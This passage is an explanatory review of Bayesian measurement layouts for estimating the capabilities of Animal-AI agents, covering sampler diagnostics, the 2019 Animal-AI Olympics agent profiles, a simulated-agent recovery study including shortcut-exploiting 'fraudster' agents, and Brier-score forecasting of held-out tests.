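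The sampler uses gradients, so it needs smooth formulas. Burden and colleagues therefore replace maxima and minima with generalised means, and logical "and" and "or" with products and sums. A generalised mean can closely approximate a maximum. For chances of 0.88 and 0.12, it gives 0.82 with *p* = 10 and 0.87 with *p* = 50, against a true maximum of 0.88. With a very large *p*, the formula bends so sharply that it probably brings back some of the difficulty that smoothing was meant to avoid.

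The hidden quantities must also be continuous, so the sampler could not handle the yes/no capabilities in the hand-worked example. It can handle the lava capability, which is a probability. Task features can be yes/no because the analyst knows their values, so the sampler doesn't have to explore them.

### Settings and checks

Burden and colleagues write each layout once and fit it separately to each agent, so adding or removing an agent can't change the estimates for the others. They ran two chains per agent, discarding the first 1,000 draws of each, during which the sampler tuned its step size, and keeping the next 1,000. Each agent's posterior is therefore a collection of 2,000 profiles. The computation was light enough to run on the free version of Google Colab without a graphics processor.

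A chain only approaches the posterior in the long run, so the analyst has to check that it has run long enough and explored the whole posterior. *Divergences* are one warning sign. The sampler follows each path in finite steps, and where the posterior curves sharply, the steps can overshoot and send the path far off course. Betancourt regards any divergence as a reason to distrust the estimates. Smaller steps may fix this, but if they don't, the analyst may have to rewrite the model or use stronger priors. According to *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (Gabry, Simpson and colleagues, 2017), some divergences are false alarms because the software applies a rough threshold. The paper recommends plotting where the divergences occur, since real trouble usually shows up as a cluster.

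*R-hat* compares chains that started in different places. It divides the spread of the pooled draws by the typical spread within one chain. If the chains have converged to the same posterior, the ratio is close to 1. Suppose one chain settles around a navigation ability of 2 and the other around 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The usual version, which splits each chain in half to detect drift, gives an R-hat of about 1.15.

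*Effective sample size* adjusts the number of draws for the correlation between successive draws. If the correlation is 0.5 between draws one step apart, 0.25 at two steps, and so on, then 2,000 draws contain about as much information as 667 independent ones. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) recommends at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. It also revises R-hat, because the older version fails to detect when chains have the same average but different spreads.

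The 2023 checks fall short of these standards. Burden and colleagues report no divergences in the Animal-AI fits, but they give neither R-hat nor effective sample size, and they ran two chains where Vehtari and colleagues advise four. Tešić and colleagues later ran four longer chains for their layouts of cooperative agents and reported both R-hat and effective sample size. The number of chains matters most if the posterior has two separate peaks. If each chain is equally likely to get stuck on either peak, two chains miss one of the peaks half the time, and four chains an eighth of the time.

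This is probably not a serious worry for the Animal-AI layout, which is smooth and has only four hidden quantities, but it may matter for the object permanence layout. Burden and colleagues fitted the object permanence layout to 30 simulated agents, and for most of them the standard deviation of the noise level was 0.03 or less. For agent 19 the noise level was 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.34. Two chains stuck at 0 and 0.68 would produce these figures. Other explanations are possible, including a posterior with two peaks that both chains visited, and R-hat would help distinguish them. If there are two peaks, though, 0.34 is a poor summary, because hardly any draws would be near it.

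These checks test the sampler, not the layout. R-hat can be 1 even when the layout omits an important capability, because the chains can agree on the posterior of a bad model. To detect a bad model, Gabry and colleagues recommend generating artificial results from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones. For an Animal-AI agent, an analyst might check whether the success rate for small, distant rewards is the same in both. This is a weaker test than predicting instances the model has not seen, because the real results have already shaped the model.

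### Predicting a new instance

A full prediction for a new instance averages over the plausible profiles, which in practice are the 2,000 that the sampler kept. In symbols:

p(new pass | results) = ∫ p(new pass | profile) × p(profile | results) d(profile)

Using whole profiles preserves the connections between capabilities. In the hand-worked example, the agent passed the two simple tasks and failed the combined one, which led to beliefs of 0.86 that it has navigation, 0.86 that it has memory and 0.30 that it has object permanence. The probability that it has all three is 17%, lower than the 22% found by multiplying these beliefs, because the failure counts most heavily against an agent with every capability the task needs. The predicted chance of success on another combined task is 0.18, whereas an analyst who worked from the three separate beliefs would get 0.21. Researchers usually publish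 a profile as an average for each capability, which leaves out these connections.

The averages also conceal how much the analyst has learned. Here is Juohmaru's profile before and after the 69 instances, with each mean followed by its standard deviation:

| Quantity | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation ability | 2.65 ± 1.53 | 2.50 ± 1.08 |
| Visual ability | 0.95 ± 0.55 | 0.92 ± 0.44 |
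| Right-left bias | 0 ± 1 | 0.14 ± 0.85 |
| Noise level | 0.50 ± 0.29 | 0.26 ± 0.17 |

The two ability estimates barely moved from where they began, in the middle of their scales, but the tests made extreme values less likely. The evidence that Juohmaru has a rightward bias is very weak. If the posterior for that bias is roughly bell-shaped, there is only about a 57% probability that the agent favours the right.

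The uncertainty about navigation ability carries over into predictions. Juohmaru's chance of succeeding on the easy instance is 0.39 if its navigation ability is one standard deviation below the mean, and 0.53 if it is one above. Only more test results, on instances that test navigation, can narrow this range. More draws from the sampler won't, because even with an effective sample size of only 400, the simulation error in the mean navigation ability would be about 0.05, far smaller than the standard deviation of 1.08.

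A wide posterior matters even when the average prediction is right. Take two agents, each with a 50% predicted chance of success on a task that demands only object permanence. The first has been tested thoroughly and succeeds half the time. The second is the untested agent in the hand-worked example, which succeeds either 90% or 10% of the time. The chance of ten successes in a row is about 0.1% for the first agent and 17% for the second. The second agent's failures would also cluster, so anyone relying on it for many similar tasks risks failure on nearly all of them. A handful of further tests would probably show which success rate the second agent has, but they would barely change the forecast for the first.

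## What did the method show about the Animal-AI Olympics agents?

Juohmaru and the other agents in the first study came from the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics competition. The organisers kept the tests secret until the end, so entrants had to train their agents without knowing what they would face.

### The arena and the competition

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the arena as competitors first knew it. The agent is a sphere inside a small fenced area. It sees a grid of coloured pixels from a single forward-facing camera and senses its own speed. At each step it can move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or do nothing. It can't jump or hold anything, but it can climb ramps and push boxes. Coloured balls stand for food. A green ball gives a reward and ends the test, a gold one gives a reward but usually lets the test continue, and a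 red one gives a penalty and ends the test. The agent also loses a little reward at every step, so it does better by finishing quickly. Experimenters build the tests from walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks, and they can turn the agent's view black to simulate switching off the lights.

The competition had 900 tests, with 300 tasks in three slightly different versions each. Most of the tests adapt published animal experiments, according to *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020). For example, an agent might have to go round a barrier to reach food, or find an object that has rolled out of sight, which researchers have also tested in chicks a few days old. An agent passed a test if its total reward exceeded a threshold, which usually meant collecting all the available food in time.

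Sixty teams competed for four months. They could train their agents in any arenas they liked, but when they submitted an agent, a private server returned only the number of tests it had passed. Animal researchers similarly record only a subject's first attempt at a new problem, since later attempts may show what it has learned about that apparatus. Most teams used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Denys Makoviichuk, whose agent Trrrrr won, also gave it a small reward for moving upwards, which taught it to seek out ramps.

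The agents did well on simple food-fetching and badly on most other tests. According to the Animal-AI Olympics website, the best score on object permanence was 23 out of 90, and the top ten teams averaged 9%. They averaged 2% on tests that required tool use.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer version with buttons that release food, sign boards, food that ripens or decays, and an option to hold the agent still while it watches something happen. Researchers have added more than 12,000 object permanence tests and 260,000 basic ones, and they have tried language models in the arena. The original tests remained hard for newer algorithms. Voudouris and colleagues trained one called Dreamer-v3 on one variant of every task and tested it on all three. Even with this advantage over the 2019 entrants, it would have come 25th in the competition, two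 places ahead of a simple hand-coded agent. Children aged 6 to 10 did better overall than Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, although both agents beat the children at fetching food in an open arena.

### One layout, 68 agents

Burden and colleagues chose fetching food in an open arena for their first layout because the task's features relate to an agent's abilities in a fairly obvious way. They used the results of 68 agents on 69 of the tests (23 tasks in three variants each). They fitted the layout, with its four task features, to one agent at a time and used no information about how the agents worked.

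Distances in the study range from 0 to 5.3, but the arena is 40 units square and the earlier analysis of the same competition has distances of up to about 50. The study's unit is therefore probably ten arena units. If so, Juohmaru's navigation ability of 2.50 corresponds to 25 arena units, more than half the length of a side.

The table shows the posterior means and standard deviations for seven of the 68 profiles. The values come from the full results table in the 2023 version of the paper, because the running text is sometimes inconsistent with that table. For example, the text gives Thursday's bias as 1.14 in one place and 0.73 in another, and it gives daydayup a visual ability of 0.92, which is Juohmaru's figure.

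| Agent | Tests passed | Navigation (0 to 5.3) | Vision (0 to 1.9) | Bias (positive = right) | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trrrrr | 99% | 4.79 ± 0.41 | 1.85 ± 0.08 | −0.13 ± 0.86 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Juohmaru | 54% | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 | 0.14 ± 0.85 | 0.26 ± 0.17 |
| AirbrainNM | 54% | 1.50 ± 0.70 | 1.32 ± 0.40 | 0.23 ± 0.80 | 0.22 ± 0.16 |
| daydayup | 52% | 3.48 ± 1.26 | 0.74 ± 0.46 | 0.08 ± 0.98 | 0.48 ± 0.20 |
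| sparklemotion | 36% | 0.40 ± 0.38 | 0.59 ± 0.45 | 0.01 ± 0.81 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| Thursday | 30% | 0.71 ± 0.50 | 0.34 ± 0.29 | 1.14 ± 0.76 | 0.06 ± 0.06 |
| MadStorks | 28% | 0.39 ± 0.33 | 0.32 ± 0.27 | 0.19 ± 0.79 | 0.08 ± 0.06 |

Across all 68 agents, the estimates of navigation and vision are positively correlated. The best agents are near the top of both scales, since no test was hard enough to reveal the limits of their abilities, and the worst are near zero on both. Some of this correlation probably comes from the model, because when an agent fails nearly every test, its failures lower both estimates.

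The profiles are more informative for mid-ranked agents. Daydayup and AirbrainNM passed almost the same number of tests, 36 and 37, but daydayup has the higher estimated navigation ability and AirbrainNM the higher estimated visual ability. If the posteriors are roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 90% chance that daydayup is the better navigator and about an 80% chance that AirbrainNM has the better visual ability. The average profiles predict different chances of success for a large reward straight ahead at distance 4 (size demand 0.2), 35% for daydayup and 15% for AirbrainNM, but similar chances for a tiny reward at distance 0.5 (size demand 1.8), 36% and 32%. Daydayup's noise level is 0.48, so nearly half the weight in its predictions goes to a constant that doesn't depend on the task.

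### Conforming and non-conforming agents

Like Burnell and colleagues before them, Burden and colleagues contrast Juohmaru, whose failures are related to distance and size, with sparklemotion, whose failures are hardly related to either. The agents' noise levels are similar, at 0.26 and 0.31, and each is well within the other's uncertainty. Their predicted chances of success differ more clearly. On the easy and hard instances worked through earlier, the layout gives Juohmaru chances of 0.48 and 0.13, and sparklemotion 0.33 and 0.20. The noise term adds 0.20 to each of sparklemotion's predictions, which is more than half of the agent's overall success rate.

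The layout estimates sparklemotion's bias at 0.01, although Burnell and colleagues had found that this agent mostly missed rewards on its right. Their analysis covered 99 tasks, so the pattern may come mainly from tasks that the later study left out. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

Thursday has the largest estimated bias in the study, at 1.14, though zero is within two standard deviations of that estimate. It passed about as many tests as MadStorks, which has similar vision but lower estimated navigation ability (0.39 against Thursday's 0.71). Burden and colleagues attribute this to Thursday's habit of moving right even when the reward is on the left. The bias does account for failures on the left: at distance 1, the layout gives Thursday a navigation performance of 0.16 for a reward on the left, compared with 0.37 if it had no bias. But for a reward on the right, the bias raises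 the figure to 0.65, so Thursday would do slightly better with the bias than without it if equal numbers of rewards were on the left and right at this distance. The bias would probably lower Thursday's overall score only if more of the rewards were on the left.

Another eleven agents each passed 26% of the tests and have almost identical profiles, with a navigation ability of about 0.35 and a rightward bias of about 0.7. They probably behaved in much the same way. It is mildly reassuring that separate fits to similar agents gave similar results, but the similarity also means that the study contains fewer than 68 distinct agents.

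### Hidden food and darkness

The competition's website sorts the 69 tests by type. In 33 of them, the agent can see the food from the start. In another 18, the food may be out of view at first, so the agent may have to look for it. One of the layout's four features, for rewards that start behind the agent, partly covers these tests. In the remaining 18, the lights go out at some point, and nothing in the layout represents darkness.

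The website also names the agents with the best score on each type of test, and Juohmaru is among those that passed all 33 tests with visible food. It passed 37 tests altogether, so if the two records describe the same runs, it passed only 4 of the other 36. The records don't match perfectly, because the website lists Koozyt_AnimalAI_alpha as passing all 33, while the study's table implies only about 30 passes for that agent on the whole set. But if they are roughly right, Juohmaru seems to reliably fetch food it can see and rarely succeed when it has to search for food or carry on in the dark. That doesn't look much like a gradual decline in success as rewards get smaller or more distant. Distance and size could still appear to matter if the tests with hidden food or darkness tended to have smaller or more distant rewards.

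The fitted layout does not describe such an agent well. It gives Juohmaru a 61% chance of passing the easiest centred instance, and an agent with that chance would pass 33 tests in a row less than once in a million attempts. Part of the reason for the poor fit is that the curve's slope is fixed. If one unit of distance is ten arena units, the chance of navigating successfully falls from 88% to 12% over 40 arena units, the full width of the arena.

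Darkness may also explain other odd results. When Burden and colleagues plotted results by size and distance, two stronger agents, y.yang and 41Animals, both showed failures along a diagonal band. The paper attributes y.yang's failures to noise and suggests that a bias may account for 41Animals's. Since both agents show the pattern, the tests in that band may share a difficulty that the layout leaves out. An analyst could check whether darkness is that difficulty by adding a feature for it and a memory capability to handle it, then seeing whether the noise levels fall.

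### Predicting tests the layout had not seen

Burden and colleagues also tested the layout's predictions. They randomly set aside 20% of the instances (about 14), fitted the layout to the rest, and predicted the results for the ones set aside. They did this 15 times and averaged each agent's *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A score of 0 is perfect, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tests, the layout scored better than predicting the agent's average success rate every time.

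Of the 68 agents, 33 fall in that range, including the eleven with nearly identical profiles. Burden and colleagues claim no such advantage for the rest, whose results are easy to predict from the average alone. If an agent passes 90% of its tests, always predicting 90% scores about 0.09, and predicting the average for an agent like Trrrrr scores about 0.01. The result is encouraging because better predictions would be most useful in the middle range. The size of the improvement is hard to tell, since the paper plots these scores without listing them.

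The test was also fairly easy. The 69 instances are variants of 23 tasks, so when an instance was randomly held out, there was a 97% chance that at least one other variant of the same task stayed in the fitting data. Repeating the split 15 times reduces the influence of a lucky draw but adds no new tasks. The result therefore supports predictions about arenas much like those already seen, but doesn't show how well the layout would predict a different kind of task.

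The only baseline in the comparison is the average success rate, which ignores the task features. Burnell and colleagues had already predicted performance better than the average did, using task features without capabilities. A comparison with their model, or with an ordinary regression on the same four features, would show whether the hidden capabilities improve on predictions from the features alone.

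Even very accurate predictions would not prove that the capability estimates were right, because an agent that can't search for hidden food and one that can't see small rewards may fail many of the same tests. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows these agents' true abilities, which makes it hard to judge the method from this study. They suggest that estimates could improve if analysts concentrated on tests near the difficulty at which an agent starts to fail. Running the agents on new tests of this kind would check the estimates directly. The code for Trrrrr and ironbar is public, but each failed only one of the 69 tests, so researchers would first need to build harder ones.

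## Does the method recover abilities that are known in advance?

In a second study, Burden and colleagues split into two teams to check the method against known abilities. Team A decided what each of 30 imaginary agents could and couldn't do, and simulated its results on a large set of tests. Team B saw the results but not the descriptions, built a measurement layout, and tried to infer each agent's abilities.

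The agents were imaginary because training real ones with chosen levels of so many abilities would have been extremely difficult. Team B had some information to start with, because both teams knew the tests and the general abilities, biases and obstacles they involve.

### The battery

The tests come from O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence In Animal-AI: GEneralisable Test Suites), a collection of object permanence tasks built in the Animal-AI arena. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues presented it in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (2022). Burden and colleagues used 2,188 instances from the collection, which were based on three kinds of animal experiment.

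The cup tasks copy a test for primates, in which an experimenter hides a reward under one of three cups and the animal picks a cup. In the arena, the agent watches a green ball fall behind one of several walls, then climbs a ramp to fetch it. It can't come back down, so it fails if it chooses the wrong wall. In the grid tasks, the ball drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. The chick tasks adapt an experiment on day-old chicks. The ball rolls away and the lights go out. In the dark, the ball turns left or right and ends up behind a wall. When the lights come back on, only one place in the arena could be hiding it.

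Each kind of task also has control instances, which look much the same but never hide the ball. The cup controls have transparent walls or no walls, and the grid controls have holes too shallow to hide it. An agent that fails both a cup task and its control probably has trouble with ramps or lava. Another 521 basic instances test whether the agent can steer towards a reward, climb ramps and avoid lava, skills an experimenter can usually take for granted in a chick or an ape.

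Only 586 of the 2,188 instances require object permanence: 359 cup tasks, 191 grid tasks and 36 chick tasks (under 2% of the battery). The published counts for the control instances can't all be right, because the groups add up to 2,780, not 2,188.

### The invented agents

Team A designed four types of agent.

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | Passes everything; passes half of all instances at random; wanders about |
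| Single weakness ("Achilles heel") | 11 | Passes 95% of instances, but only 10% of those with lava |
| Context-specific | 12 | Passes the basic and cup tasks, fails the grid and chick tasks |
| "Fraudster" | 2 | Lacks object permanence, but goes to where it last saw the reward |

Team A generated these agents' results from rules, without running any agent in an arena. Each rule gave an agent's chance of passing each instance. An agent with poor eyesight, for example, had a 10% chance with the smallest rewards, 30% with the next size up, and so on in steps. Because the rules did not come from a measurement layout, the check is harder than one such as Prunty and colleagues', which used the same formula to generate the results and to infer the capabilities.

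### Team B's layout

Team B's layout has nine task features, and nine hidden quantities in each agent's profile. Seven are capabilities: object permanence, memory, vision, navigation on flat ground, and coping with ramps, lava and platforms. The other two are a right-left bias and a noise level. The capabilities for ramps, lava and platforms are probabilities, and the rest use the logistic curve:

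flat navigation = σ(ability − distance + bias × side)

vision = σ(ability − (5 − reward size))

memory = σ(ability − seconds hidden)

The layout multiplies all the parts together, then adds noise as before.

Object permanence has the most complicated formula, and the brackets in the published version don't balance. The explanation in the appendix implies the following reconstruction:

object permanence = memory × σ(48.4 − (48.4 − (ability − 4 × positions)) × occluder)

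The variable *occluder* is 1 if something hides the reward and 0 otherwise. When it is 0, the formula reduces to σ(48.4), which is almost exactly 1, so object permanence has no effect on a test where nothing is hidden. When it is 1, the two 48.4s cancel and leave σ(ability − 4 × positions). *Positions* is the number of alternative places where the reward might be, from 1 to 11, and 4 is the longest time in seconds that any instance hides the reward. The demand, 4 × positions, is 8 for a task with three cups (two alternatives) and 44 for a grid with 12 holes (11 alternatives). In the main text, the demand is instead the number of positions multiplied by the time the reward is actually hidden.

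Because memory multiplies the rest, an agent that forgets quickly will do badly on hidden rewards whatever its object permanence.

The published priors also appear to contain mistakes. The table of formulas gives flat navigation a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, although the scale runs to 56. Agent 2 passes half of all instances at random, so its results carry no information about navigation, and the model estimated its flat navigation ability at 26 ± 17. The fitted model probably used a uniform prior from 0 to 56, which would give a similar result.

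### How well Team B did

Team B read each profile and wrote down what sort of agent it seemed to be. Burden and colleagues judged about 75% of these descriptions correct, a figure that is approximate because it rests on their own judgement. Team B identified all five reference agents and most of those with a single weakness. It was partly right about the context-specific agents and wrong about both fraudsters.

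The layout accurately recovered some agents' known weaknesses. Agent 6 passes only 10% of instances with lava, and the layout estimated its lava capability at 0.08. Agent 9 has the same trouble with ramps, and its estimated ramp capability was 0.14. The layout correctly placed both agents' other capabilities near the top of their scales.

Agent 11, with the poor eyesight, is a better test of whether the layout can find a threshold. Its estimated visual ability was 3.6. Vision's demand is 5 minus the reward's size, so the agent should see a reward of size 1.4 half the time. Under Team A's rule, the agent's chance of success is 50% at size 1.5. The layout's curve is too shallow, though, as a comparison at each size shows:

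| Reward size | Team A's rule | Chance of seeing the reward at ability 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 29% |
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 70% | 65% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 83% |

The estimate is right about where the agent begins to struggle, but the fixed slope makes it too hopeful about tiny rewards.

Burden and colleagues also put every capability on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between the estimated and true values. They calculated it once for all 30 agents and once for the 13 whose rules involved only features that the layout included. Because squared errors add up, one can estimate the approximate error for the other 17 from these two figures.

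| Capability | All 30 agents | The 13 agents | The other 17 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 | Under 0.1 |
| Flat navigation | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Leaving out a relevant feature nearly tripled the error for object permanence, which the battery was designed to measure. The errors for ramps were the largest in every column, including for the 13 agents that the layout should have suited, so the claim that the model was accurate for those agents is slightly overstated.

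Vision estimates, by contrast, are worse for the 13 agents than for the whole group, and nearly all the vision error in the study comes from those 13. They presumably include the reference agents, because removing every agent whose rule mentions colour, look-alike hiding places, the last place the reward appeared or the type of task leaves exactly 13. A reference agent that passes half of its tests at random has no particular visual ability, so it isn't obvious what true value its estimate should be compared with. The layout's estimate of agent 2's visual ability was 2.9 ± 1.7, almost the same as before any results were included. That is sensible, but a measure based only on averages will count it as a mistake if the nominal true value is far from the middle.

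### Forecasting held-out tests

Burden and colleagues also fitted the layout to 80% of the simulated results and predicted the other 20%, about 440 instances per agent. The layout's Brier score was better than that of the agent's average success rate for 21 of the 30 agents, equal for 4 and worse for 5. The mean score was 0.127 for the layout and 0.178 for the average success rate.

They split each Brier score into two parts, and lower is better for both. *Calibration* measures how closely the forecasts match actual pass rates. For all the instances given a 70% chance, for example, it is the squared gap between 70% and the share the agent passed. *Refinement* is the rest of the score, which depends on how well the forecasts separate the instances the agent passes from those it fails. For a group of instances with the same forecast and an actual pass rate *r*, it is r × (1 − r).

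Suppose an agent passes every instance without lava and fails every instance with it, and half the instances have lava. Forecasting 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the refinement term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.25. Forecasting 90% without lava and 10% with it is off by 0.1 in each group, so the calibration term is 0.1² = 0.01. The refinement term is 0 because each group contains only passes or only failures, so the Brier score is 0.01.

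The following agents show the range of results.

| Agent | Team A's design | Brier score, average success rate | Brier score, layout | Layout's calibration | Layout's refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes everything | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.000 |
| 2 | Passes half at random | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| 6 | Usually fails with lava | 0.250 | 0.067 | 0.011 | 0.056 |
| 12 | Favours the right | 0.235 | 0.218 | 0.003 | 0.215 |
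| 15 | Fraudster | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| 23 | Passes only basic and cup tasks | 0.250 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| 29 | Fails only grid tasks | 0.152 | 0.098 | 0.056 | 0.040 |

The layout predicted agent 6's results about as well as possible. Agent 6's rule involves chance, so even a forecaster who knew the rule would expect to score about 0.07. Agent 2 passes at random, so a forecast can beat its average pass rate only by luck. The other two agents that tied with a score below 0.1, agents 3 and 4, were also reference agents that seldom passed anything.

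The layout's loss on agent 1, which never fails, came from forecasts that were typically about 15 percentage points too low. Burden and colleagues blame the prior, arguing that Bayes' rule can never quite exclude an outcome that the prior allowed. But the layout had about 1,750 consecutive passes to learn from. If it had been estimating a single pass rate with a uniform prior, that many passes would have raised the estimate above 99.9%. The curve's fixed slope is again a more likely cause. The layout estimated agent 1's memory at 4.8 seconds, the highest value in the study, and with that memory the formula gives only a 69% chance of remembering a reward that has been hidden for 4 seconds. More testing would not fix this, but letting the data determine the slope might.

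By contrast, Team B correctly said that Agent 12 favoured the right, and the estimated bias of 6.3 was far too large to be due to chance, but the forecasts hardly improved. The agent's navigation ability is 52, so for a reward 30 units away on the left, the margin is 52 − 30 − 6.3 = 15.7, and the layout predicts almost certain success in navigating there. Under Team A's rule, the agent has a 30% chance of success for any reward on the left. The layout's bias can make a difference only for rewards near the far end of the arena. The layout attributed much of the remaining effect to noise, estimated at 0.35. A bias applied directly to the final chance of success would probably have described this agent much better.

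### Features the layout left out

Agent 23 has the biggest improvement in the study, from 0.250 to 0.012, but Team B's diagnosis of it was wrong. Team A designed it to pass the basic and cup tasks and fail everything else, so its object permanence works in only one setting. The layout had no feature for the type of task. In this battery, the grid and chick tasks have platforms and the cup tasks don't, so the layout gave the agent low estimates for handling platforms and for object permanence. Those estimates explain the results nearly perfectly. Burden and colleagues call this a reasonable assessment given the tests, which seems right, since the data could not distinguish an agent that fails on platforms from one that fails on grid and chick tasks. Telling them apart would require cup tasks with platforms.

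The layout made several mistakes of this kind with the context-specific agents. Agent 29 passes everything except the grid tasks. Those have the most hiding places, so the layout gave the agent a low object permanence of 12, enough for three cups but not for a grid with 8 holes. Agent 19 passes only basic and chick tasks. It fails the cup and grid tasks, which both have ramps, so the layout estimated its ramp capability at 0.01.

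Agents 7 and 8 reacted to colour, which Team B's layout did not include. Agent 8 usually failed if the wall hiding the reward was bright green, and agent 7 had similar trouble with bright red. The layout inferred that agent 8 had a slight weakness with lava. Lava had nothing to do with that agent's rule, and Burden and colleagues suspect that chance produced the pattern. The layout also inferred a weakness with lava for agent 7. Team A's description of agent 7 mentions lava as well as colour, but the agent passed 85% of the tests, while agent 6, which does fail on lava, passed 53%, so lava alone can't have troubled agent 7 much. The layout's forecasts tied with the average for agent 7 and were slightly worse for agent 8.

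The noise level does not always rise when the layout is missing something important. It rose for some of the context-specific agents but stayed at 0.01 or below for agents 7 and 8. This may be because the layout predicts that even a flawless agent will sometimes fail, as agent 1's forecasts show, so it can fit occasional failures from an unmodelled cause without any noise.

Team B had the colour values, which the battery records for every wall. Burden and colleagues explain that it either didn't notice certain features or didn't think of them as a source of bias. They count it in the method's favour that an imperfect layout still gave useful results. This seems right for prediction, but the results are less reassuring for diagnosis, because the analyst sees a confident profile whether or not the layout is flawed.

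### The fraudsters

Agents 15 and 16 go to the place where they last saw the reward. This is the right cup on a cup task and the right hole on a grid task, so they pass both. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain that the battery includes chick tasks partly to detect this strategy. Because of the blackout in those tasks, the reward does not end up where it was last visible. The cup and grid tasks detect a different strategy, heading for the largest wall in sight. That often works in the chick tasks, but the three cups have walls of equal width and the grid has no walls.

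So the battery contained the evidence, but the layout did not detect it. Agent 15 passed 99% of its tests. Its estimated object permanence was 50, the maximum, and its noise level was 0. Team B classified it as high-performing with no particular weakness, and agent 16 as having a slight bias to the left. If Team A recorded the fraudsters' true ability as zero, they account for most of the overall error of 0.28, since two complete misses out of 30 would on their own give an error of 0.26 on object permanence.

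The misses occur because the layout gives every instance equal weight. Agent 15 fails 10 to 30 of the 2,188 tests, and those failures are the only results that distinguish it from an agent with object permanence. The layout has no feature that marks them as special, so it treats them as chance failures on tests with few hiding places.

Burden and colleagues suggest giving some groups of instances more weight, so that the chick tasks count for more when an agent does well elsewhere. This could work, but the analyst would have to choose the weights, and the posterior would no longer reflect the evidence actually collected. It seems simpler to add a feature for whether the reward is still where the agent last saw it, along with a capability or bias that uses this feature. The chick tasks would then serve the purpose Voudouris and colleagues intended. Both remedies require the analyst to have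 thought of the trick beforehand.

Comparing the agent's pass rate on each type of task with the rate that the fitted layout predicts is an easier safeguard, and it doesn't need the right guess. Agent 15 fails only on chick tasks, and only 36 of the chick tasks in the battery require object permanence, so this comparison would have shown a large gap at once. Gabry and colleagues recommend this kind of check for Bayesian models in general, but Burden and colleagues don't report one.

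### Would the forecasts survive a different mix of tests?

The held-out tests came from the same mix as the tests used for fitting, which favours the average success rate as a predictor. An agent that passed 53% of the fitting tests will pass about 53% of the held-out ones. Burden and colleagues argue that the layout's advantage over the average would grow if the mix changed. If someone removed the easy instances, the average would be wrong, but the layout's forecasts, which depend on each instance's features, should be about as good as before.

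The paper does not test whether the layout predicts better than an agent's average pass rate when the mix of tests changes, but its agents are simple enough to work through some cases by hand. The layout does predict better for agent 6. If every test contained lava and the agent passed 10% of them, predicting its average of 53% would give a Brier score of about 0.27, while the layout's prediction of about 8% would give 0.09 (lower is better).

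If agent 23 were tested on a new mix of cup tasks that also have a platform, its layout would predict failure nearly every time, because it estimates that the agent can't handle platforms. But the agent passes cup tasks, so the layout's Brier score would be close to 1. Always predicting the average success rate of 51% would score about 0.24. This layout improved on the average more than any other under the old task mix, but it would do about four times worse than the average under the new one.

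Even for agent 1, which is perfect, the layout would predict only about a 56% chance of success if every test hid the smallest reward for 4 seconds, though the average would still be right. The argument is therefore sound when the layout has found the real reason for an agent's failures and the curve has about the right shape. A random split of the same battery can't test either condition. Holding out a whole type of task, such as every grid instance, would be a better test, and it could use the existing simulated results.

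### Simulated agents and trained ones

Team A's agents are in most ways easier to profile than real ones. Each tends to have one clear weakness and to be strong everywhere else, and Team A drew each result separately, so the layout's assumption that results are independent was guaranteed to hold. The agents are harder to profile in some ways, because they can have weaknesses no one would expect, such as panicking at bright green walls.

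Voudouris, Liu and colleagues ran ten trained agents on 4,202 tasks of the same kinds. Five used Dreamer-v3 and five used PPO, both widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, and each agent had a different training programme. Only two of the ten passed more than 40% of the basic tasks. None passed more than about 7% of the cup or grid tasks that require object permanence, whereas children aged 4 to 7 passed 61% and 69% of them respectively. If an agent can't reach a visible reward, its results give very little evidence about whether it tracks hidden ones, and the layout would probably return an estimate close to its prior.

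Some agents also had odd combinations of strengths and weaknesses. One Dreamer agent, trained on all the basic and control tasks, passed 70% of the grid controls but only 18% of the basic tasks. The basic tasks include detours round walls and lava, which might explain the gap, but a layout that assumes complex tasks need the simple skills plus something more would have trouble accounting for it. Agents trained on more kinds of task often did worse on the basic ones, perhaps because they had forgotten some of what they learned first.

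The same study includes a hand-written agent that would suit a test midway between using invented results and using trained agents. It approaches any reward it can see, turns away from lava, goes around walls, and remembers nothing. Its abilities are known in advance because they are in its rules, but its results come from actual runs in the arena, accidents included. It passed 99% of the basic tasks, 11% of the hidden cup tasks, 4% of the hidden grid tasks, and 49% of the hidden chick tasks. The last figure is high for an agent without memory, probably because a chick task often offers only two places to look. A layout fitted to this agent should put its memory near zero, but the chick tasks, which catch the fraudsters, are the most likely to push that estimate too high.

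## When can test results determine a capability?

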